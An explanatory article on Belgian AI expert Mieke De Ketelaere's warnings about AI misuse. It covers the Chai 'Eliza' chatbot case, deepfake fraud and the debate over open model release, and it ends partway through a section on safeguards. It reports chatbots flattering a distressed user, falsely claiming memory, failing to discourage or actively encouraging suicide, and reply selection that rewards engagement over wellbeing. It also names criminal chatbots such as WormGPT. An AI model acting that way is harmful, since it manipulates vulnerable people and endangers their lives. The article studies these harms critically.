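# Mieke De Ketelaere's warnings about criminal and malicious misuse of AI

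## Who Mieke De Ketelaere is and where she has warned about misuse

Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere is a Belgian engineer and an adjunct professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at Vlerick Business School. She speaks and writes for a general audience about how AI affects people and the planet. In this work she warns that people can turn AI tools against those who use them, for example when a fraudster picks up a freely available tool or a chatbot's maker designs it to play on a lonely person's feelings.

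Misuse of an AI system means using it with the intent to deceive, exploit or harm someone. Accidents and system faults are not misuse, although De Ketelaere often discusses all three together. Since 2023 her warnings have mostly concerned generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Her most frequent example is ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI.

### Career

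De Ketelaere holds a master's degree in civil and industrial engineering, with a specialisation in robotics and AI. The fullest account of her career is *Mieke De Ketelaere*, from her speakers' agency, A-Speakers. She began a doctorate in AI at the University of Auckland in New Zealand but left before finishing it because her academic convictions clashed with the medical world at the centre of the research. AI then went into one of its "winters", a period of little funding or interest, and she moved into business software, working at IBM, Microsoft, SAP and SAS. In 2019 she became AI director at imec, a Belgian research centre for nanotechnology and digital technology, but she has since left that post.

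De Ketelaere teaches sustainable, ethical and trustworthy AI at Vlerick. Her first book, *Mens versus machine* (Man versus Machine), came out in Dutch in November 2020, and the English e-book, *Wanted*, followed in June 2021. The Belgian trade magazine Computable named her IT Person of the Year 2024, a month after she presented *Yoko en de magische ster* (Yoko and the Magic Star), a fable for managers about people and machines.

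At SAS, De Ketelaere ran customer intelligence, the analysis of what customers do and will do next. This gave her experience of commercial persuasion before she began to criticise chatbots for it. In an interview with the marketing agency MultiMinds, *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021), she recalled looking for new ways to "get into customers' heads" by day and preaching on stage in the evening about the moral handling of personal data.

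### Public statements since 2020

In June 2020 De Ketelaere wrote an opinion piece about safeguards for AI in De Tijd, a Flemish business daily. In the MultiMinds interview of 10 March 2021, she described risks from well-meaning companies. She advised a company to decide whether a system should run without a human in the process by first asking whether it makes decisions about an object or a person, whether it affects one individual or a group, and whether the effects are immediate or develop over years. A web shop's recommendations do little damage, but a personalised news feed may polarise a society over time, and a program that selects job candidates may repeat old prejudices. She also mentioned the failure of a face-recognition model trained in the West and used in Asia, which she attributed to the business not telling the data scientist enough.

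Her first book seems to have dealt with similar cases, judging by those that Celina Buyle, an adviser at the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise (VLAIO), retold in its *Podcast Mens versus machine* in 2022. In one, Amazon's experimental recruitment system marked women down because it had learned from the CVs of earlier hires, most of them men. In another, a bank's algorithm turns down a loan and the customer wants to know why. Nobody set out to do harm in either case. De Ketelaere gave an interview in November 2022, shortly before a keynote at the European Parliament and three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interview, European Science-Media Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence* (2022), opens with a computer scientist, an engineer, a business manager and a sociology student who each mean something different by AI.

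On 28 March 2023 the French-language daily La Libre Belgique reported on a Belgian man who had taken his own life after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot named Eliza. The paper also ran an interview with De Ketelaere, Lovens's *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (2023). She said ChatGPT worried her less than people at work on the dark web and "developers who play with the minds of fragile people". She was now accusing people of acting in bad faith, which she had not done in the 2021 interview.

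On 15 April 2023, De Ketelaere and Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, filed their *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023) with the Belgian data protection authority. Chai Research is the American company behind the app on which the man had met Eliza. On 3 June, the Safe AI Companion Collective, a small group of AI and privacy experts, submitted its *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) to the federal economy ministry's consumer contact point. Besides De Ketelaere and Dewitte, the collective's *About us* lists Thomas Ghys, who runs a privacy-audit platform, and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. The collective wants to use existing law to hold accountable the companies that supply the underlying models, the app providers and the individual developers.

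When De Ketelaere received her award in 2024, she told Computable that the advance of AI must not damage human rights, and that the technology moves extremely fast and "laat soms nog steken vallen" (still drops a stitch now and then). She was much more specific around the end of that year on the podcast *Pondering AI*, where she and Kimberly Nevala, an adviser at SAS, discussed outsiders who get hold of powerful tools, chatbots that people become attached to, and developers who release products without explaining them.

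Misuse is also a regular topic in her talks. The agencies A-Speakers and nexxworks both advertise a keynote on "10 commandments" for companies that adopt AI, and their descriptions list misuse and manipulation among the risks of generative AI. The same words, "misbruik en manipulatie", appear on the Dutch flyer for De Ketelaere's lecture *AI: The good, the bad and the ugly*. Another keynote, "Don't Fall into the Chatbot Trap", which nexxworks listed in 2026, is about what happens when a digital companion starts to manipulate the person who confides in it. It draws on two years of research and on users' stories.

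Two long interviews on misuse, with Lovens and Nevala, can be read in full. Her talks are public only as advertisements of a few paragraphs, written by the agencies that sell them. These can show that she raises a subject but are poor evidence of what she argues about it. A-Speakers also mentions radio and television appearances but doesn't list any.

The interviews clearly show that De Ketelaere is in favour of AI. In 2021 she called herself "a firm believer of the value of AI". Even in the harshest interview, with Lovens, she said that ChatGPT and the newer chatbots can be very interesting tools for certain tasks. At the end of the podcast she asked listeners to go on believing that AI is "a fantastic technology", and she said that she uses ChatGPT to write and translate. She said that the collective is "not against" companion chatbots and wants them to be safe. She also earns her living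 among companies that use AI. Vlerick Business School's *Mieke De Ketelaere* lists seats on three advisory boards and work as a senior adviser on AI, and according to Computable she coaches young technology firms.

Her agencies even present the warnings as a way of protecting AI, promising in their descriptions of the "10 commandments" talk that it will help businesses avoid "another AI winter". De Ketelaere had reason to take that seriously. She graduated in 1994, during the last one, and told MultiMinds that the shortage of money and interest drove her out of academia. On this view, misuse is one of the things that could make the public lose trust in the field.

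### Crime, manipulation and unintended harm

De Ketelaere tends to discuss crime by outsiders alongside manipulation by a chatbot's makers and accidents. These differ in who acts and why, so a measure that works against one may not work against another. For example, checking who gets access to a tool can stop a fraudster, but it doesn't stop a company from designing its own product to hold on to lonely users.

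De Ketelaere said in the podcast that engineers like to show what their technology can do and forget that it also reaches people with "different moral standards". Those who understand the tools, she said, "can be using them against us without us knowing". Belgium has had a clear example, though it is not one of hers. The public broadcaster BRF reported on a deepfake video in which Prime Minister Bart De Wever seemed to advertise an investment project that would pay 500 euros a day. Anyone who paid the 250-euro registration fee lost it. A deepfake is image or sound, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, notes in *Deepfakes* that apps with simple controls, often built on open-source software, now let anyone produce a convincing one from a short text prompt.

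How easily an outsider can get such a tool depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse, limit or log each request. De Ketelaere usually says "open source" where the narrower term would be "open-weight". When she asks for some tools to go back "behind closed doors", she means API-style access.

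The people who build or run a chatbot can use it to manipulate its own users. The typical product is the companion chatbot, which its makers design to act as a friend, partner or confidant. In the Lovens interview, De Ketelaere gives the example of a developer who can make a bot's character "jealous" or "controlling" as easily as "loving". The complaint against Chai Research adds a commercial motive. Users of the app could build bots and offer them to other users, and the company ranked the most popular ones based on user engagement and average conversation length. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte objects that such a system leaves part of the responsibility for safety to independent developers and rewards them for engagement.

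Whether this is misuse depends on intent, which is hard to establish from outside. Someone who writes a controlling character to exploit the people who talk to it is misusing the system, but someone who writes an identical character as role play may not be. Chai Research, which ranks bots by engagement, wants revenue, and it may or may not have considered what long conversations do to a person in distress. The ranking shows that the company rewarded engagement, but not that anyone there wished to harm a user.

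De Ketelaere told Nevala about a harm that nobody intended, "a toxic mix that was maybe unwanted": generative AI that talked like a human being reached the public just after the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were lonely and the young in particular had grown used to social media. She had been drawn in herself while writing a book at night, when she began talking to her Google Assistant because nobody else was around and it answered. She had not expected people to become attached in the same way to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a companion, but she now sees people ask it how to approach someone they like.

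De Ketelaere looks mainly to testing, explanation and rules to guard against harm of this kind, and she repeatedly refers to system cards and the AI Act. A system card, which she also calls a "model card", is a developer's document on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what its risks are. The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. Both can also matter for deliberate misuse, since a developer who has to write down a tool's risks may have to consider who else will use it.

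Her wording does not always distinguish manipulation from accident. One of her keynotes is titled "AI & the Banality of Evil", after the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for the great wrong that ordinary people can do when they do not think about their part in it. A-Speakers' description refers to "self-delusion" in certain AI development teams. People who delude themselves are careless, perhaps culpably so, but they have not set out to hurt anyone. She had made a more serious charge about Eliza, that somebody was amusing himself with the user through the chatbot.

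## The Eliza chatbot case and her charge of deliberate manipulation

De Ketelaere learned of Eliza from the dead man's family. According to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), the widow's father heard De Ketelaere discuss ChatGPT on *Terzake*, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, and call on the technology giants for more accountability and transparency. He emailed her about his son-in-law's death. She met the family, put the widow in touch with the newspaper and sat in on the interview, which lasted about two hours.

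### The six weeks with Eliza

The couple, whom La Libre calls Pierre and Claire, were in their thirties and had two young children. Pierre was a health researcher who had put his doctorate on hold. Over about two years he had read obsessively about climate change, withdrawn from his family and become very religious. He had come to believe that only technology could solve climate change. A year before his death, well before he knew of the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

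Eliza was a character in the Chai app, which ran on the company's own version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The conversations began with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. La Libre's journalists read them and found that Eliza's replies agreed with Pierre almost systematically and never contradicted him. As he came to treat the character as a person, the replies grew stranger and included a claim that his wife and children were dead. He eventually suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet, and nothing in the replies discouraged him. Claire and her relatives discovered the conversations only after his suicide.

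### De Ketelaere's reading

In her interview with Lovens, De Ketelaere said the first exchanges looked like any conversation with a chatbot. She became suspicious when she saw exclamation marks and answers such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks". She concluded that "we obviously have someone who, via the chatbot, is having fun with Pierre".

At first she thought developers were typing the replies themselves. She then joined the online discussions of the people who made characters for the app, and learned that the rules did not allow them to write replies live. They could, however, import extracts from human conversations to make a character sound more like a person, and set its personality with keywords such as "naive", "depressed" or "benevolent".

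She found further support in Eliza's claim to remember an earlier discussion. "A chatbot does not remember", she said, and added that such a bot will claim to be tired or to have had a busy day to appear human. Some models she had seen did not do this, and she attributed the difference to the human dialogue that makers could insert into Chai's standard model.

### Human-sounding replies with nobody typing

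A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next and adding one. Its output therefore depends heavily on its training data, and Chai's engineers had trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explained in the Chai Research paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that standard conversational data had led to "bland and uninteresting responses". Characters in novels swear, sigh and complain about their jobs, so a model trained on their dialogue will produce "Oh, God no…" wherever a character might plausibly exclaim it.

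All of the app's chatbots used the model trained on novels, according to a second company paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). The company also frequently retrained that model on recent user conversations, so "Work sucks" may simply echo what people typed to their chatbots.

Chai's engineers also developed software that chose between possible replies. Irvine and colleagues took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user answered it. They trained a second, smaller model to predict this label. For each user message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the one that the smaller model scored highest.

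In one live test this made conversations about 50 per cent longer. A version that also counted whether users had asked for a different reply kept about 30 per cent more users active after thirty days than a chatbot without the scoring model.

Under this scoring, a reply that persuades a distressed person to put the phone down and call a doctor gets a low score because it ends the conversation. A reply that flatters them or asks them to confide more is more likely to score well. The software can therefore favour manipulative replies even if nobody wrote them deliberately. Irvine and colleagues published their paper in March 2023 and tested the method on selected groups of users, so it is uncertain whether it shaped Pierre's conversations.

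The claims of memory and fatigue have a similar explanation. "Of course I remember" is a likely continuation when someone has just mentioned an earlier talk, and "I'm tired" is a common answer to a question about someone's day. A chatbot can produce both without remembering anything or being tired. De Ketelaere called the claim of memory a lie, but a lie requires a speaker who knows the claim is false.

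She was largely right about the missing memory. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for people who submit models to Chai, gives a default context window of 512 tokens, which means a model can take into account only a few hundred words at a time, and older text drops out. But her statement was too absolute, since a model can still use the text in the window. Chai's programming documentation also includes a function that fetches a conversation's earlier messages, so some makers could have given their bots a longer record.

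She was also right that other models behaved differently, although training explains the difference better than imported dialogue does. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) pointed out that the developers of ChatGPT and Google's Bard trained them not to present themselves as emotional beings. Chai did the opposite. Its co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had modified it to be "more emotional, fun and engaging."

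### How makers gave a character its personality

De Ketelaere described the makers' tools accurately. According to Chaiverse, a Chai character consists of a name, a persona and an example conversation supplied by its creator, who could paste in a real human exchange. Lu and colleagues described a simpler route for ordinary users, who picked keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", added a picture and a name, and published the character on the platform for others to talk to. The characters Vice found there included "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend".

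In the setup the guide describes, the persona stays in the context window throughout a conversation and may fill up to half of it, while the example conversation drops out as the real one grows. If Chai worked this way in early 2023, a pasted example dialogue would have set Eliza's tone at the start but had little direct influence weeks later, when the persona would have mattered much more.

Chai's staff knew that a combination of traits could produce an unsafe character. Lu and colleagues described a filter that ran thousands of logged conversations through each new character, used an automatic classifier to check the replies and rejected characters that seemed unsafe. They measured progress across the platform by the share of words that appeared on a list of terms for hate, self-harm, sex and violence. This is a weak measure of emotional pressure, since one of Eliza's replies to Pierre,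 "I feel that you love me more than her", contains no such terms and would count as safe.

### What the evidence shows about intent

De Ketelaere herself had found that the chatbot's makers could not type replies live. This is consistent with Chai's documentation, in which the app handles each message by calling a program that returns the reply as text. A programmer might have passed messages on to a person, but she offered no evidence that anyone did, and that person would have had to answer Pierre morning and evening for six weeks.

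Someone could still have designed the character in advance to hurt whoever used it, but her evidence for this is thin. She described a community that was "there to have fun", including a member who called himself "Pervert Bully", and mentioned phone numbers in England, India and the United States. This suggests that some makers had unpleasant tastes, but she did not connect any of them to the Eliza that Pierre used.

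The company itself, rather than a hobbyist, may have made Pierre's Eliza. Vice reported that Eliza was the name of the app's default bot, and that a search also brought up several Elizas created by users, each with a different personality. If Pierre used the default bot, the company had made it. The persona settings of his Eliza would probably show who made it, but neither De Ketelaere nor the newspapers published them.

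Her claim also shifted during the interview. She first said that a person was toying with Pierre, but later spoke of "a form of uncontrolled intervention on the part of developers" and a resulting risk of manipulation. The evidence supports the later, more modest claim well.

Her remark that "we are in the dark web" was wrong if she meant it literally. The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only with special software that hides who and where they are, whereas Chai is an ordinary commercial app. Its current listing in Apple's App Store names the company as the seller, offers subscriptions from $13.99 a month and promises that "you'll feel like you're talking to a real person". The developer package was also public. On its page for the package in the main public index of Python software, Chai invites makers to join the company on WhatsApp and Discord. The latest release dates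 from February 2022, about a year before the case, according to piwheels' *chaipy*. The Safe AI Companion Collective based part of its complaint on the app's wide availability in the Apple and Android stores. She seems to have meant that many makers hid behind nicknames and that nobody outside could tell what they were doing. That is a fair criticism, but "dark web" suggests a criminal underworld rather than an app sold openly.

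The best evidence that a chatbot can encourage suicide without a malicious maker came from the Flemish daily De Standaard. Its journalists downloaded the app, created a character called Shirley and pretended to be depressed. A few replies tried to cheer them up, but later ones encouraged suicide, and the app showed no warning or referral to a helpline. The test was small and the journalists were looking for failures, so it can't show how often the app responded like this. It does show that the app could do so even when a character's creators meant no harm.

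Rialan told De Standaard that the bots were meant as friends, that the company never intended to hurt people and that its very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that was supposed to appear when a user mentioned suicide. His co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that they had "worked around the clock" on the warning after hearing of the death. The app still produced very harmful material when Vice tested it with explicit requests.

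### Who bears responsibility

Claire told La Libre, "Without Eliza, he would still be there." The paper reported that the psychiatrist Pierre saw from time to time felt the same.

VRT had known about the case for weeks but did not take part in the interview with Claire, because it could not find out whether Pierre had had earlier psychological problems, a psychosis or medication that might have affected his behaviour. La Libre reported the earlier crisis but printed only a small part of the six weeks of conversation. The American psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote that nobody could fully establish causation and that Pierre was clearly already vulnerable. He still thought the chatbot may have contributed, since a competent professional would have recognised the danger and urged immediate care.

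Some people reject the accusations against chatbot companies altogether. The journalist Kevin Roose, whom Voinea, Register and colleagues quoted in a 2026 article on harm and responsibility, summed up one such view, that the accusations are "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". On this view, parents and lawyers are blaming technology for young people's wider mental health problems.

Voinea and colleagues, who work mainly in ethics, disagreed. They compared chatbots with novels and video games, which can also move people who know that the characters are invented. A game developer, unlike a novelist, can correct a work that people already have. A chatbot company has less control than a game developer over the exact words, because each user's messages shape the replies. But it still chooses the chatbot's initial personality and can block topics, update the product and monitor its use. They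 concluded that such companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even when they cannot fully control the output.

Chai fits this description closely. Lu and colleagues wrote that the company logged every exchange and periodically reviewed conversations for safety. It could therefore have discovered that its characters were encouraging people in distress, although there is no evidence that anyone at the company read Pierre's messages before he died. The American lawyer Matt Perault told Document Journal that he could not comment on who was ultimately liable for Pierre's death, but that a judge would probably deny the platform the protection US law gives to sites hosting other people's content.

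Even without malice, a company that selects replies to prolong conversations can end up with a product that affects a dependent user much as a manipulative person would. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The selection software does not qualify if manipulation requires someone who intends to influence another person covertly, but it may if behaving as though it had that aim is enough. Either way, the known facts about Eliza point more to careless commercial design than to misuse. De Ketelaere's later account to Nevala, in which humanlike AI arrived at a time of heightened social and personal anxiety, fits those facts better than her first one and does not assume that someone was secretly tormenting the user.

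### Later companion-chatbot cases

The next widely reported death involved a larger company, Character.AI. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The legal scholar Henry Fraser noted the similarity to the Belgian case and described Chai as Character.AI's main competitor. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

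## Deepfakes, fraud and freely available tools: why she says engineers overlook misuse

De Ketelaere suspected bad intentions behind Eliza, but she takes a kinder view of the engineers whose tools end up with fraudsters. She explained this view most fully in December 2024, in *Challenging AI with Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, her episode of the Pondering AI podcast with Nevala. She describes these engineers as enthusiasts who share what they make without considering everyone who might use it.

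### The engineers' blind spot

De Ketelaere said she had just uploaded ten pictures, typed a short prompt and got almost realistic images of herself in any situation she wanted, "all with free stuff". She said results like these inspire engineers, herself included. Engineers who want to show off "are not bad people", she said, but they forget who else can get the same tools, algorithms and data sets.

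She then discussed the custom of sharing AI openly, and named Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for anyone to download. She accepted that sharing is very helpful in some areas of IT but doubted that it suits every kind of AI. Some of the shared tools also come without documentation.

She did not name the image tool. Such software usually starts with a model already trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. It then either adjusts the model slightly on the user's photos, until the model links the face to a label, or supplies the photos as a reference with each prompt. Neither method depends on whose face it is, so a stranger who copies ten photos from a public profile will get much the same result as the person in them, unless someone checks whose photos they are.

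The example shows how little skill a convincing fake now takes. It is weaker as an argument against open sharing, because De Ketelaere uploaded her pictures, which suggests she used a service running on a company's servers. The operator of such a service can ask for proof of consent or close an account, but nobody has that control over someone running a downloaded model at home.

The same technique can cause severe harm. The Belgian Police's *One click, lifetime damage* deals with "deep nudes", AI-made nude images of people who did not consent to them, and mentions a former Miss Belgium who has spoken publicly about her experience. The police describe deep nudes as a direct attack on a person's privacy and dignity, though they do not regard every deepfake as harmful.

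Engineers may also overlook misuse because the work is split among separate teams. A-Speakers' description of her keynote on companion chatbots refers to a "dislocated AI supply chain". One team trains a model, another adapts it, and a third builds an app around it, so the first team may never learn who uses the result.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

De Ketelaere supported her argument with a short history of OpenAI. "Version 2 of ChatGPT" was open, she said, and the company saw that it was creating deepfakes, so it put GPT-3 behind an API and made people explain why they needed access. Version 3.5 was then "just wide open", she said, because of investors and the race between companies.

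She meant GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. It could write text but not make images, sound or video. People feared misuse closer to what Duursma (2019) described in *Deepfake Technologie*, where a user supplies a headline and the system produces a fake news report at the press of a button. OpenAI's announcement did compare such text with deepfake images, which may be where she got the word.

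She also had the order of events wrong. OpenAI worried about misuse before it released the full GPT-2 model; it did not close the model after discovering deepfakes. It first published only a small version, followed by larger ones, and released the full model nine months later, in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Her account of GPT-3 is much better. From June 2020 OpenAI offered it through an API, and applicants had to describe how they wanted to use it. The company said this would make it easier to respond to misuse. But it also wanted revenue, and few outsiders could have run such a large model anyway.

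ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, was "wide open" in the sense that anyone with an account could use it free of charge. It was never open-weight. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the company could still ban users. (OpenAI did release separate open-weight models in August 2025.)

Her main point holds despite these corrections. In about two and a half years, OpenAI went from asking people to justify their access to admitting almost anyone who signed up. But this history complicates her proposal to put some tools "back behind APIs", because ChatGPT has always run on the company's own servers. OpenAI relaxed its screening of applicants after GPT-3, so returning to the earlier practice would mean checking who the users are and what they intend to do.

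The OpenAI story also fits poorly with her explanation of why engineers overlook misuse. People at the company discussed malicious uses in public in 2019, and three years later it opened its chatbot to everyone. If it did so because of investors and competition, as she said, OpenAI knew about the risk and accepted it. Teaching engineers to think about criminals would help those who do overlook misuse, but it would do little about commercial pressure.

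### Belgian cases of impersonation and fraud

De Ketelaere did not mention a specific fraud or victim on the podcast, and in the Flemish press she has spoken mostly about chatbots and AI's energy use. The Belgian cases below, which she did not cite, are a fair test of her claim that people with bad intentions already have these tools.

The fake investment advertisement used an AI-generated copy of Prime Minister De Wever's voice and behaviour. According to BRF, the video circulated on Facebook and X, and international criminal gangs were behind it. Such gangs regularly impersonate politicians and other public figures.

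The 250-euro fee may have been only the first payment. *Online financiële fraude en scams in een artificiële intelligentie wereld*, a 2025 factsheet from the European Banking Authority and its sister authorities for insurance and markets, describes how an investment scam usually unfolds. An advertisement with a celebrity's picture leads the victim to a website or chat group with professional-looking advice. The victim pays in a small amount and then larger ones, and the fraudsters break off contact when the victim tries to withdraw the money. Afterwards someone may pose as an official and offer to recover the money for a fee. Fraudsters use AI to make the offers convincing and to run fake social media accounts that win the victim's trust.

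Deepfake videos of Crown Princess Elisabeth circulated on Facebook in March 2026 and the Palace took action, De Hert (2026) reported for VRT in *Deepfakevideo's van kroonprinses Elisabeth circuleren op Facebook, het Paleis neemt nodige maatregelen*. Public figures are easy to imitate because so much footage of them is available.

In another case, someone used the likeness of the former television presenter Tatiana Silva to deceive a man on WhatsApp, sending him false identity documents and videos that addressed him personally, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Used in Identity Theft Scam Targeting Tatiana Silva* (2026). The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated summary classes the financial side as an attempted scam. The fraudster made new material for a single target, whereas the De Wever video addressed everyone in the same words.

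AI has also changed ordinary fraud. Commissioner Olivier Bogaert of the federal police's Computer Crime Unit told the French-language broadcaster RTBF that criminals already use AI to win their victims' trust. They can record the voice of someone the victim trusts and generate new messages from it. They can also invent a bank employee who speaks the local language with a regional accent. Reporting on his remarks, BRF noted that this is very useful to gangs abroad without native speakers. Criminals can also use AI to produce documents with the right letterhead and vocabulary.

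Luxembourg's regulator makes a similar point about older scams in its dossier on deepfakes (ALIA, 2026), which lists calls from someone pretending to be a grandchild, "shock calls" about an invented emergency, and romance fraud. Fraudsters can compile details about a target from public profiles, write a personalised script and have it translated without mistakes. In Luxembourg, which has three official languages, clumsy translation used to give people some warning. The EBA factsheet still lists bad grammar as a warning sign but adds that AI helps fraudsters hide it. It also suggests that families agree on a secret word, in case a familiar voice calls and urgently asks for money.

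Europol, the EU's police agency, has issued broader warnings. In its 2025 assessment of organised crime, based on data from police across the EU, it said that cloned voices and live deepfake video made new kinds of fraud, extortion and identity theft possible. Corder (2025) reports in *Europol warns AI is making organized crime ‘more precise and devastating’* that Europol also linked AI to an increase in child sexual abuse material online. In a separate assessment of internet crime, covered in Belga News Agency's *Europol fears growing use of AI tools by cybercriminals*, Europol wrote that new technical possibilities were lowering the barriers for criminals.

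This is good evidence for De Ketelaere's claim that people with bad intentions have the tools, but much weaker evidence for her claim that open sharing gave them those tools. None of these Belgian reports names the software the fraudsters used. It could have been a downloaded model, a paid commercial service or software made by a criminal.

Earlier fears about deepfakes have not all come true in the expected form. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) reports that the reality in politics has been more complicated than many experts first expected and that people use synthetic media for much more than disinformation, though it still treats deepfakes as a threat. Fraudsters, however, don't need to sway an electorate to succeed, because a deepfake only has to persuade a few people to pay.

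### What the figures measure

The Belgian cases include no euro figure for the losses caused by AI alone. Bogaert's numbers come closest to an official estimate, but they concern a scheme in which criminals pose as a large company, such as an energy supplier, and ask customers to pay their bills into a new account. Citing statistics, he said that between 16 and 20 per cent of the people contacted fall for it. He calculated that if that share of a company's million customers each paid 100 euros a month into the wrong account, the criminals would collect 16 to 20 million euros.

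That sum is an illustration, not a recorded loss. It assumes that the gang reaches every customer and that the success rate holds at that scale. The percentage also doesn't separate letters written with AI from those written without it, so it cannot show whether AI made the scheme more successful.

A factsheet by Veiligheidscoalitie Den Haag, a security partnership in The Hague, puts deepfakes specifically at 6.5 per cent of all fraud cases. The number seems to come from a survey by Signicat, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in the problem. The factsheet uses it in a discussion of attacks on organisations' identity checks, which differ from a fake video on Facebook. The figure would also exclude any fraud in which AI only wrote the emails.

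Court cases can show AI's role more clearly. In *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*, van Dijke (2026) reported for the Dutch broadcaster RTL on a deepfake fraudster who opened almost 50 bank accounts and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. But one conviction in the Netherlands can't show how common the method is in Belgium.

Better Belgian figures would require the police and banks to record whether each fraud involved AI. Often they could not know, because a victim who remembers a convincing voice on the telephone may not be able to tell whether it was a clone or a skilled human impersonator.

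### Whether to restrict access

Nevala objected to De Ketelaere's proposal that there is no clean line between open and closed systems, and that closing a system does not guarantee that nobody comes to harm. De Ketelaere agreed immediately. "It's not as easy as that", she said, but she thought that leaving everything open was probably not the best way either.

The argument for restriction is strongest where a developer may need to withdraw access after release. A developer can block criminals who use a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

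Supporters of open models reply that outsiders need the same access to find faults and build defences. A researcher with a model's parameters can examine and test it without the developer's permission, and a bank can adapt it to detect fraud without sending customers' data to another company. In her inaugural lecture in July 2026, Ana Isabel Barros of the Dutch research organisation TNO argued that AI can also help investigators by revealing patterns and connections earlier, although better AI alone will not be enough (TNO, *Criminals are using AI smarter and smarter*, 2026).

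Another of De Ketelaere's recommendations depends on open sharing. Later in the same episode of Pondering AI, she advised companies to save energy by using a pretrained algorithm instead of training their own, and many companies get such algorithms from platforms like Hugging Face. Her proposal therefore makes sense only for selected tools, as she phrased it, but she did not say which ones or who should choose them.

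Criminals also misuse closed models. In *AI-criminaliteit*, Schuilenburg and Soudijn (2024) cite a BBC report of chatbots built on ChatGPT that generate and send messages to swindle people. They name Crafty Emails, WormGPT and FraudGPT, as well as DarkBART, which criminals made as a dark-web version of Google's chatbot.

Their list includes tools built on both closed and open models. BBC journalists built Crafty Emails themselves to test whether OpenAI's tool for making custom chatbots would help a scammer, and it did. The security company SlashNext traced WormGPT to GPT-J, the open-weight model that Chai had adapted for its characters. WormGPT therefore supports De Ketelaere's worry about open models, while Crafty Emails shows that closed ones can fail too. OpenAI could tighten its tool afterwards, but nobody could recall GPT-J.

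A gang can imitate De Wever without the newest model. Free tools were already good enough for De Ketelaere's pictures in 2024, and copies of older models will stay in circulation whatever developers do next. Restrictions on future releases could limit new abilities, but they would come too late to prevent face and voice cloning. Banks and the platforms that carry the advertisements probably have a better chance of stopping that kind of fraud.

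### Whether developers still underestimate misuse

De Ketelaere began by describing what engineers "don't realize", then corrected herself to "what we didn't realize enough in the past". The past tense is more accurate for the largest developers. In May 2024, half a year before the podcast, OpenAI published a report on covert influence campaigns that had used its models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and that a Telegram bot had helped romance scammers write more convincing messages.

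A company that employs people to investigate such cases has clearly thought about criminals, but it may still underestimate how many there are. The companies decide what to publish, and they can report only the misuse they detect. A report also doesn't show that a company would delay a profitable product because of what it found.

Barros observed that criminals often adopt new technology faster, and with fewer restrictions, than the organisations fighting them. So even a developer who takes misuse seriously may not learn of a new method until people have lost money to it.

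The word "underestimate" applies best to the smaller developers and hobbyists who upload models to sharing platforms, the group De Ketelaere had in mind when she mentioned Hugging Face. Many have no staff to look for misuse. Once someone downloads a model and runs it privately, its maker has no logs to examine and may never learn that it was used to produce a fake advertisement.

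## The safeguards she calls for and what has become of them

Restricted access is one of the safeguards De Ketelaere asks for, and most of the others come from older industries. She recalled on Pondering AI that the car of the 1950s got families to the beach quickly but was dangerous until seat belts, driving licences and road signs were introduced. She wants a similar framework for AI. She developed most of these ideas with companion chatbots in mind, so they address manipulation by a chatbot's makers better than fraud by outsiders.

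### Testing for effects on people

De Ketelaere told Lovens that a new medical treatment must be tested for side effects before it can be sold, whereas the makers of ChatGPT and similar chatbots did "the exact opposite". She blamed the race to build an AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can. She wants chatbots tested for their effects on users, which is separate from testing whether their answers are correct. She later told Nevala that even neuropsychiatrists do not know the long-term effects.

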